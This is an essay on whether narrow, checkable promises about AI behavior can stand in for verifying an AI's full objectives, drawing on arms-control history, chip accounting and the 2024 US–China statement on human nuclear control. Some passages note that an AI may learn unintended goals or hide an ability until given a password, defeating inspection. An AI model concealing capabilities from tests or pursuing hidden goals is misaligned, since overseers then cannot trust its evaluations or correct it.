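# Narrow verifiable commitments about AI behavior as a substitute for verifying an AI's full objectives

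## Why check one behavior instead of an AI's whole set of goals

A narrow verifiable commitment is a promise that another party can check about one limited aspect of how an AI system behaves or how people use it. For example, a government might promise that its AI systems will never attack a rival's computer networks. This promise restricts nothing else, so the same systems may still seek profit, scientific results or military advantage by other means.

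Rival states or companies would find it easier to cooperate if each could see what the other's AI is trying to achieve. But inspectors have no reliable way to determine a modern AI system's full objectives, meaning everything it is disposed to pursue in all the situations it may meet. This difficulty has led to interest in promises about a single behavior, which is much less to check, although such a promise may cover too little to support a deal.

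### Deals that both sides want and neither trusts

Two parties can both prefer a deal and still fight, or race, because neither trusts the other to keep it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem and usually explain it with a bargaining model of war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein works through a simple version in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. A and B dispute a pot of resources. War gives each a chance at the whole pot but destroys part of it. If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each side. Any peaceful split that gives A between 40% and 60% is better than war for both.

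*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that draws on the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why states fight. Each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, and states struggle to commit to the terms of a settlement.

The commitment problem is clearest when power is shifting. Suppose that A's chance of winning in the same example will rise to 90% in a few years. A can sincerely offer an even split today. Once stronger, though, A could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the pot from war and would accept no less, leaving B with at most 28%. Fighting now is worth 40% to B, so B does better to attack at once if the years after the shift count for much more than the years before it. Neither side has lied or miscalculated, and Goldstein notes that such problems can lead to war even under perfect information.

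Scholars dispute how much this explains. Powell (2006) cautioned that the idea explains little if each war has its own route from broken trust to fighting. A shift in power supplies a common mechanism, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account is incomplete because it does not explain how costly fighting would cure the lack of trust that started the war. Their objection concerns what war accomplishes, so it does not make a rising power's bare promise any more reassuring.

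### What AI adds to the problem

Goldstein expects AI to produce large and sudden shifts in power, because AI systems improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI can help build better AI. He writes about war between AI systems and humanity, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the commitment argument to states competing to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks), and warns of pre-emptive war before one of them builds it.

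In repeated dealings, the injured party can punish a betrayal the next time. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that quick detection and response can sustain cooperation even between fairly impatient parties. But a single successful betrayal could rule out later punishment if the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, a case examined in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). That paper takes the assumption of a decisive advantage from people who favor racing and does not argue for it.

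A neural network's goals are also hard to inspect. The network is a large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs score well by some measure. Programmers do not write the goals in, and no weight is labeled with its purpose. Goldstein describes two ways the result can differ from what the designers wanted. The score may be a poor measure of what they intended, or the network may learn a goal that fits the training environment but produces unwanted behavior in a new one. Two networks could therefore behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards.

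The Effective Altruism Foundation writes, in a research agenda on cooperation among advanced AI systems, that the credibility of an agent's commitments probably depends on how interpretable the agent is to others, and that advanced systems are unlikely to have easily identifiable goals. The claim about goals is a forecast, and research on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a network) may weaken it. But explaining how a network handles the cases researchers have studied would not fully explain its objectives, which also cover cases nobody has thought of.

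The same agenda describes how readable agents could cooperate. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit computer programs that can read each other's source code. If each program cooperates exactly when the other's code is identical to its own, both cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. Rival states are unlikely to run identical systems, so they would have to understand each other's code, not just compare it. They would also need proof that the code they are shown controls what the system does. In the agenda's toy example, two robots must each press a button, but a robot may not press the button its program outputs.

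### Lowering the target

The proposed alternative is to check a behavioral property of the system, which requires establishing less than checking its goals would. A behavioral property is a statement about what the system does, or never does, under stated conditions, and a check can determine whether it is true or false.

Checking one behavior also reveals less, which may matter as much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. A complete reading of a military AI's objectives would probably expose its owner's plans as well as demonstrate its owner's good faith. So there would be a case for narrow checks even if interpretability research succeeded completely.

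Even a narrow commitment can be hard to verify. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, while proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of several kinds. "Never attacks" is a negative claim of this kind. Inspectors handle such claims by starting from what a state has declared and looking for omissions. They can also track a finite input such as computing power. The more of it they can trace to permitted work, the less remains for anything hidden.

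### A goal, a behavior, a capability limit, a use

People who propose "restrictions on AI" often have quite different promises in mind.

A promise about a goal concerns what the system is trying to achieve. The Effective Altruism Foundation discusses one example, the surrogate goal. An agent adopts an extra goal that it does not really value, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal and do the agent little real harm. This works only if the threatener believes that the agent will act on the surrogate, which is hard to establish because of the opacity problem. Katzke and Futerman ask for something more ambitious, writing that a superintelligence would need to adhere to moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

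A promise about behavior concerns what the system does, regardless of why. Harack and colleagues include such rules among their options for regulation, with safety tests of the model to check compliance.

A capability limit restricts what the system can do, so its goals matter less. Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against superintelligence projects. Goldstein would cap increases in AI capabilities to slow the shift in power. Harack and colleagues consider controls that would prevent anyone from creating models beyond a certain size, or models with a robust ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

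A promise about how a model is used binds people. Harack and colleagues describe a model that receives a request for help with a cyberattack. The same words could come from a security team testing its own defenses or from criminals, and the model cannot tell which. Only rules about who uses the model, and for what, can distinguish the two cases. Such rules are hardest to verify where rivals would most want them. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on data-center computations to be verifiable with the same effort.

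A party can keep one of these promises while breaking another. An AI system with hostile goals may behave well for years because it has no opportunity to act on them. A government may keep its pledge never to order an attack while its AI system starts one without being told to.

### Checkable, and enough?

Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. The value of a narrow commitment therefore depends on whether the other party can check the promised behavior, and whether that behavior, if confirmed, is enough for them to cooperate.

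Commitments that would provide more reassurance are often harder to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data center, but general-purpose chips can run almost anything, so inspectors would still know little about what the owner is doing with them. Knowing that an AI is loyal to a decent constitution would be far more reassuring, but nobody knows how to check that. A promise not to attack looks like a compromise between the two, though a rival might keep it and still build an economic or technological lead large enough to dictate terms.

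Harack and colleagues sketch a way to check AI behavior inside a data center that would let both sides keep their secrets. The inspected party runs its AI in a facility that both sides have examined, and the facility issues cryptographic commitments, which are digital seals that fix a record without disclosing it. The inspected party later brings the record to a neutral data center, which uses the seals to confirm that the record is genuine, runs the inspecting party's secret tests on it, and releases only the results. The scheme cannot by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because data can then leave and enter unseen, and this limits its use for AI agents. Clean results also do not rule out a model that conceals an ability until it receives a password.

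### How sure is sure enough

Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. What a party needs is the required confidence: the probability of compliance above which it does better by cooperating than by holding back. Holding back here means withholding cooperation, for instance by continuing to race. Suppose that A faces these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B holds back |
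|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4 | −6 |
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) to A on average, and holding back is worth 3*p*. Cooperation pays when

4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p*,

which simplifies to 7*p* ≥ 6. So *p* must be at least 6/7, or about 86%. Now let betrayal cost A only −1 instead of −6. The condition becomes 4*p* − (1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p*, and 50% is enough.

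More generally, suppose that, compared with holding back, A loses L by cooperating with a cheat and gains G by cooperating with an honest partner. The required confidence is L/(L + G). L is 6 and G is 1 in the first case, and both are 1 in the second.

The confidence A needs determines how reliable the inspection must be. Suppose A initially gives B a 25% chance of complying, and the inspection always clears an honest party. A clean result then raises A's confidence to 86% only if the inspection catches at least 17 of every 18 cheats. If the stakes are smaller and 50% confidence is enough, it needs to catch only two of every three.

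The calculation assumes that A prefers cooperating with an honest partner (4) to taking advantage of one (3). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. If taking advantage were worth 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation would never be the better choice, however confident A was in its partner. Inspection could still help by deterring cheating. If it caught half of all cheats and each lost 3 as a penalty, cheating an honest partner would be worth 3.5 on average. That is less than the 4 from cooperating, so cooperation could again be the better choice.

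Katzke and Futerman believe that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and a favorable one. In their account, the wider the margin by which mutual restraint beats mutual racing, the less confidence each side needs that the other will cooperate, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector (reading the column player's payoff first in their table, as their text requires). With these payoffs, each side needs only 1/9, or about 11%, confidence that the other will cooperate.

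That figure depends heavily on the 0. If the payoff for betrayal were −50 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the requirement would rise to 86%. Katzke and Futerman place betrayal close to a mutual race because they think racing itself threatens war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of liberal democracy. A government that expects to survive a race intact will see a much larger gap between the two. Another of their examples also sets a higher requirement. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America abstains. If the two outcomes are equally bad, America builds. To reverse that choice, a check would have to bring the 20% below 10%, which means more than 90% confidence in Chinese restraint.

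Past treaties fit fairly well with the idea that states demand more proof of compliance when a violation would harm them more. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, and Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that covert violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. The Soviet Union joined that convention and ran a large secret weapons program anyway, so the other parties were relying less on Soviet compliance than on their own estimate of how much a violation would harm them.

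## Counting missiles and launchers: the arms control precedent

Most of the world's experience of checking promises between hostile states comes from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, compared with two major ones in other areas of arms control since 1945. Because American and Soviet negotiators could not inspect each other's intentions, they limited physical items that inspectors could see and count, such as missiles and launchers. A banned missile broke the rules whether its owner meant to attack with it or only to deter an attack, so inspectors did not need to determine the owner's intent.

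### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and required both countries to destroy them by June 1991. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), the superpowers had never before agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals or to rely on extensive on-site inspections. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because finding a single missile proves a violation, while an inspector checking a ceiling also has to know how many others exist.

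Verification began with declarations. Each government told the other where its missiles were and how large each type was, and sent updates as it destroyed them. A government can lie in a declaration, but Baker points out that detailed lies are easier to expose. To disprove a false national total, a rival would have to know about many of the other side's bases. If the declaration gives a figure for each base, a visit to one of them may be enough.

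Inspectors then went to the declared sites and checked the figures, mostly by counting and measuring. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists the visits up to June 1994:

| Type of inspection | What inspectors checked | American visits to Soviet and ex-Soviet sites | Soviet and Russian visits to American sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The opening declarations | 117 | 34 |
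| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | That a site had ended its banned activity | 100 | 27 |
| Quota (short notice) | That formerly declared sites remained free of banned items | 105 | 105 |

By May 1991, inspectors had watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles. These totals match the declared stocks exactly, but inspectors visited only declared sites and could not have found missiles hidden elsewhere. The two governments left that search to satellites and, presumably, spies.

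The short-notice visits made it risky to bring banned missiles back to a site that inspectors had cleared. Each side could make 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The 105 visits in the table are the most a side could make in the first six years (3 × 20 + 3 × 15), so both sides used their full quota.

### At the factory gates

The Soviet Union planned to keep building the SS-25, a legal missile that closely resembled the banned SS-20. A plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters on similar railcars, so a satellite photograph of a train leaving the plant would not have shown which missile was on board.

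The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors outside the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They patrolled the perimeter and watched the gates but could not go inside. When a railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh it, measure it and scan it with an imaging system that showed the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. The banned SS-20 had two stages and the permitted SS-25 had three. Their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 meters long, respectively, and this 20-centimeter difference helped inspectors tell the two missiles apart.

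The inspectors could also choose a missile at random eight times a year and look inside its opened canister. If the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20, eight openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. With ten SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67%. The openings alone would therefore have made cheating on any useful scale risky, and a cheat would also have had to get past the scanner.

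To reciprocate, the United States accepted Soviet inspectors outside a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II missile. The inspectors could stop, measure and weigh any vehicle above a certain size. Monitoring at the two plants is a good example of how to prove compliance without exposing much else, since neither side had to show the other its production lines.

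These inspections ended in 2001. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) notes that the American team stayed on at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons.

The only accusation by a state of serious, secret cheating came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Washington later withdrew from the treaty. According to Baker, who draws on official American statements, the accusation came about five years after Russia began work on the missile and about two years before it finished testing. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. But the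 treaty's inspections had ended long before, so the case is evidence for the value of satellites, radar and espionage, and provides little evidence about inspections.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited long-range weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) gives the limits as 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Warheads in storage did not count. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* cites expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads on each side, so the main limit did not cover more than half of each arsenal.

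Warheads are harder to count than missiles, because one missile can carry several. The earlier START treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Under New START, inspectors counted them directly. The host opened the front end of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath without seeing the design. Negotiators dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

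Between inspections, each side notified the other of changes to its forces. *New START expires* (buzb.uz) puts the total over ten years at more than 300 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications, or about seven notifications a day.

The United States certified Russian compliance every year of the treaty's first decade, although it raised questions about details. Neither government is thought to have tried to keep forces far above the limits, which would have been the hardest test of the system. Baker counts the absence of known attempts as some evidence that both sides believed they would be caught, but it could also mean that neither side wanted more weapons than the treaty allowed.

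### From suspension to expiry

The two sides halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that Russia promised to respect the central limits but stopped carrying out the treaty's verification provisions and attending its consultative commission. The United States found Russia noncompliant from 2022 onward and took countermeasures. It based that finding on Russia's refusal to be checked and did not claim that Russia had too many warheads.

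Analysts can now only estimate whether Russia stayed within the limits. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reports an assessment that it had not significantly exceeded them. Schneider (2026), of the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Russia could have used the years without inspections to load more warheads onto its missiles, and that the true number could be much higher than Western reports suggest. Satellites are poorly suited to detecting this kind of violation because the extra warheads would sit inside existing missiles. The treaty's inspections were largely meant to rule it out.

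Political conflict ended the checks when each side had most reason to want them. START, an older treaty, had explicitly allowed a similar interruption by letting a party suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. The treaty included this exception because neither military would accept restrictions on moving its weapons to protect them.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without an American response (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). No binding limit now applies to either country's strategic weapons.

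The United States wants a treaty that includes China and covers Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia wants any wider treaty to include Britain and France, and China refuses to join. American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi agreed in February that talks should start quickly, according to the Kremlin. In late September, DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) quoted the Kremlin's spokesman complaining that they should already have begun. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks.

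Russia's offer would have kept the commitment without the means to verify it. States have sometimes accepted such arrangements. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify a 2002 treaty on strategic weapons once START's inspections lapsed, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a large arsenal is expensive to maintain. Inspections were less necessary because Russia had so little incentive to cheat.

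### When the count misses the danger

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers. The Soviet Union refused inspections for fear of spying, so each side counted the other's launchers with satellites and other remote sensors. The agreement was fairly easy to verify, but it did not limit the number of warheads. Both sides were free to replace single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. With three warheads per missile, 1,000 launchers hold 3,000 warheads instead of 1,000. Warhead numbers climbed while the launcher count stayed within the agreed limit, so a party could verify SALT I with high confidence and still face a growing threat.

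The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, has the opposite fault. Its ban covers the whole danger, but whether work is banned depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and without inspections other governments struggle to tell the two apart. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary that opposes binding AI agreements, says the secret Soviet program began immediately after the signing and was among the largest in history. South Africa and Iraq also had secret programs.

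Inspections might have helped, but less directly than at Votkinsk, where an inspector could identify an illegal missile by its length. Equipment and organisms in a microbiology laboratory can serve both permitted and forbidden work, so an inspector would have to infer their purpose from quantities, records and the presence of soldiers or munitions.

### From missiles to chips

The closest equivalent to a launcher in AI is the specialized chip. Developers train the largest models on thousands of these chips. Algorithms and data also drive progress in AI, but they are much harder to track than chips, which are physical objects.

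Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, sketches a chip accounting system that closely resembles the INF inspections. Governments would declare the machines that make cutting-edge AI chips and every such chip on their territory, giving each chip's location, technical specifications and unique identifier. They would keep data-center chips at known types of site, such as factories, warehouses and data centers, except when moving them between sites. Inspectors would check the declarations and look for chips that had been diverted or tampered with. Baker means the sketch to show that inspectors could rely mainly on methods that have worked before, and does not recommend it as policy.

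The number of chips also limits the size of a training run. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40% of that capacity. A data center with 10,000 chips then performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds there, or about 290 days. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore tolerate missing some chips, provided they found every large collection.

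The calculation has the same weakness as SALT I. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by three-quarters, the secret site needs only two years. The number of chips stays the same, but each chip provides more capability, much as each launcher came to carry more warheads. Baker acknowledges this and suggests that any threshold should change as algorithms improve. Rivals would then have to renegotiate the limit repeatedly or agree in advance on who may lower it.

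Inspectors cannot tell from a count what the chips are doing. Baker, drawing on a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, proposes building a verification mechanism into the chip, such as a log of its activity that nobody can alter without leaving traces. Inspectors would confirm that the mechanism was present and intact, then use it to check whether large training runs followed the agreed rules. Other chip mechanisms would restrict what the owner can do, not just record it.

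In 2023 Baker thought this might be technically feasible but needed a lot of research, especially on ways to check the hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate for rules on data-center computations is compatible with his view. Neither describes a working system that one government could already use on another.

Baker argues that if engineers solve these problems, the political obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies and governments would be reluctant to reveal where their data centers are or to let inspectors near sensitive equipment. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and states have accepted cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centers would be similar to or lower than that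 of inspecting civilian nuclear sites, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had about $150 million in 2022.

The IAEA's experience also suggests that inspectors of declared data centers could miss secret ones. The agency's original agreements concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, and no state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of material from one. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that these inspections missed. Iraq ran part of its weapons program in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting, and the world learned how advanced the program was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments later gave the agency wider powers to investigate suspect sites, but it still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services. Inspectors looking for a hidden data center would not have the stray uranium particles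 that have helped expose secret nuclear work.

### Does AI have an equivalent of naval tonnage?

The R Street Institute commentary, written before a 2026 meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China, rejects the comparison. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships by tonnage, which is a fairly clear measure of naval strength. The institute argues that AI has no such measure, because counting a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) reveals little about its capability. It also argues that a research program that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

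The point about parameters does not apply to Baker's proposal, because his inspectors would count chips. Harack and colleagues also want to trace computing power. R Street does not discuss chips, though its argument partly applies to them, since the link between chips and capability is loose and shifts with every improvement in algorithms. But tonnage was a rough measure too, because two ships of the same weight can differ greatly in guns, armor and crew. The institute also claims that compliant and noncompliant research look identical. That is true of a small team working on algorithms, but much less plausible for a project that occupies a power-hungry building full of registered chips for most of a year.

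The history R Street recounts suggests that a treaty can fail even when compliance is easy to measure. The naval treaty had an excellent unit of measurement, but it failed because Japan openly withdrew in 1934 and built what it liked. Other countries didn't need inspectors to notice. The commentary blames both this failure and that of the biological weapons treaty on poor verification and on how little countries lose by defecting, but only the second reason fits the Japanese case. Russia also suspended New START openly.

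Such exits could do more harm in AI. A state that leaves a naval treaty needs years to build battleships, which gives its rivals time to respond. The INF Treaty provided a similar delay by having both sides destroy their missiles. A state that has only promised not to use its chips for a large training run still owns the chips, and could start the run the day it leaves. An agreement that stores or destroys chips would give other parties more warning than one that only limits their use, but it would also require governments to give up valuable equipment with many peaceful uses.

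R Street concludes that governments should stick to dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, and avoid any enforceable limits. That would follow if every AI limit were as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention, but limits on large concentrations of chips are easier to verify, as limits on missiles are.

### What a chip count reveals about behavior

Missile limits restricted behavior by removing the means. A country with no intermediate-range missiles cannot fire one, whatever its leaders want, and missiles have few uses besides attacking or threatening other countries. Chips are different because the same data center can run both a model that designs medicines and one that breaks into computer networks.

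A chip count is evidence of what a state's AI systems can do (their capability), but hardly any evidence of what they tend to do when able (their propensity). It can help verify a promise not to train models above a certain size, but is little help in verifying a promise that AI systems will never attack a rival's networks. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a state could keep to its training limit and still have plenty of chips for an attack.

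A ban on AI attacks resembles the Biological Weapons Convention more than the INF Treaty, because similar computations can serve both defense and offense. Inspectors checking such a ban would have to learn something about the software the chips run and what it does. Baker concedes that nuclear inspectors never had to verify how anyone used information technology, so their methods are no obvious model for verifying AI use.

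## The 2024 United States–China statement on human control of nuclear use

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covered only that decision and included no means of verifying compliance.

### Three accounts of one sentence

The presidents signed nothing, so the commitment consists of what each government wrote about the meeting afterwards. The White House (2024) reported that the presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This sentence does not mention AI, but the paragraph around it is about AI and ends with a call to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

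The Chinese government published two accounts the next day. The first, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), says the presidents "stressed" the need for human control and omits the call for prudence with military AI. The second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), appeared less than four hours later. It says they "affirmed" the need for human control, and it includes the call for prudence. The change of verb may only be a translator's choice, and all three accounts apply human control to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

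Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the choice of subject to reporters that day (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*). He said the two countries had to start somewhere, with basic principles, and that human control over nuclear use was a straightforward one. He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, and was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, which tries to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

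A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that, in the reporter's description, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not say why China had changed its position. He replied only that the leaders had not reached an agreement at their summit a year earlier and that they had reached one now.

### What the promise leaves out

The statement restricts how people use AI and does not restrict the goals or abilities of AI systems. It binds the two governments only loosely, because they affirmed the need for human control but did not promise to maintain it. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, had given any assurance that he would implement the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

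A nuclear strike comes at the end of a chain of events in which sensors detect something, analysts or software judge whether it is an attack, planners draw up options, a leader chooses one, and crews carry out the order. The Lima wording covers the leader's choice, so an AI system could interpret the warning data and recommend the targets without breaking the promise.

Delegation in advance is harder to classify. A leader might order in peacetime that missiles launch automatically if an attack destroys the capital. A person would have made that decision, but nobody would make one at the time of the launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, though by most accounts a small crew of officers still had to take the last step. The Lima statement does not settle whether such a system would count as human control if software replaced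 the crew.

The statement also does not cover attacks on nuclear command systems. An AI system that blinded a rival's early-warning satellites, or cut the rival's links to its submarines, would not be using a nuclear weapon, but the rival might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and launch first. A government that fears losing the ability to give orders also has a motive to automate retaliation, so the statement does not address one of the pressures most likely to make a government break it.

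### Earlier promises and later votes

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, at a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the British and French wording as "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions." Early warning and targeting advice both inform a decision, so this promise covers earlier steps in the process than the Lima statement does.

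Congress addressed the step that follows a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed about five weeks after the Lima meeting, states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires deliberate human action. This is American policy, and Congress can repeal it without consulting China.

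The General Assembly's 2025 resolution noted what Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima, but its request was broader and a little easier to check. It called for human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear states to publish doctrines that put this into practice and to voluntarily tell other governments how they were doing so.

The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine countries that voted against the resolution. Britain and France thus opposed a text that quoted their own policy. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, states that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

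These votes are weak evidence that any of these governments wants machines to launch missiles. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it objected to a possible global regime with centralized control over the technology. If the same objection explains the nuclear vote, the United States was rejecting international oversight rather than human control.

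Russia has been more consistent. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution on military AI, which the United States supported at the time. In November 2026 Russia won a committee vote on its own AI resolution, but it expressly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

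| UN vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, committee | Military AI | 165 | 2 | 6 | Against |
| November 2025, committee | Military AI | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| December 2025, full Assembly | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |
| November 2026, committee | AI development, excluding military use | 79 | 57 | 42 | Sponsor |

None of this proves that Russia has automated any decisions about nuclear use, but the Lima statement offers no reassurance to American or Chinese planners who worry that it might.

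The Assembly's 2026 agenda again included AI in nuclear command. In the disarmament debate that October, nuclear-armed India came close to the Lima wording. Its delegate said humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### Has the Trump administration reaffirmed it?

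The Trump administration does not appear to have repeated the Lima sentence in public. It has described a different understanding, which Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the account of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions."

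This would cover large conventional attacks, which the Lima statement left out, and presumably nuclear strikes, though Bessent did not name them. But he did not define "major," and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a passage from the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but did not mention military decisions. Trump talked of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

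Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) summarizes it as covering UN reform, fuel supplies, limits on international courts and an old formula against nuclear war, with nothing on AI in nuclear command. Washington and Beijing could still clarify their understanding in the AI dialogue they set up that September (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

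### What outsiders could check

China could show American visitors two officers with launch keys, but the visitors would have no easy way to check that software cannot launch a missile without those officers.

Outsiders have some evidence of whether a government keeps humans in control of nuclear use. Published doctrine is the easiest to obtain, though a government can publish one policy and follow another. Exercises may be more informative, because foreign intelligence services may be able to observe how long orders take and which headquarters handle them. A response too fast for staff to have discussed it would look suspicious. A government could also describe its command procedures, such as a rule that two people must act together to launch, or demonstrate them.

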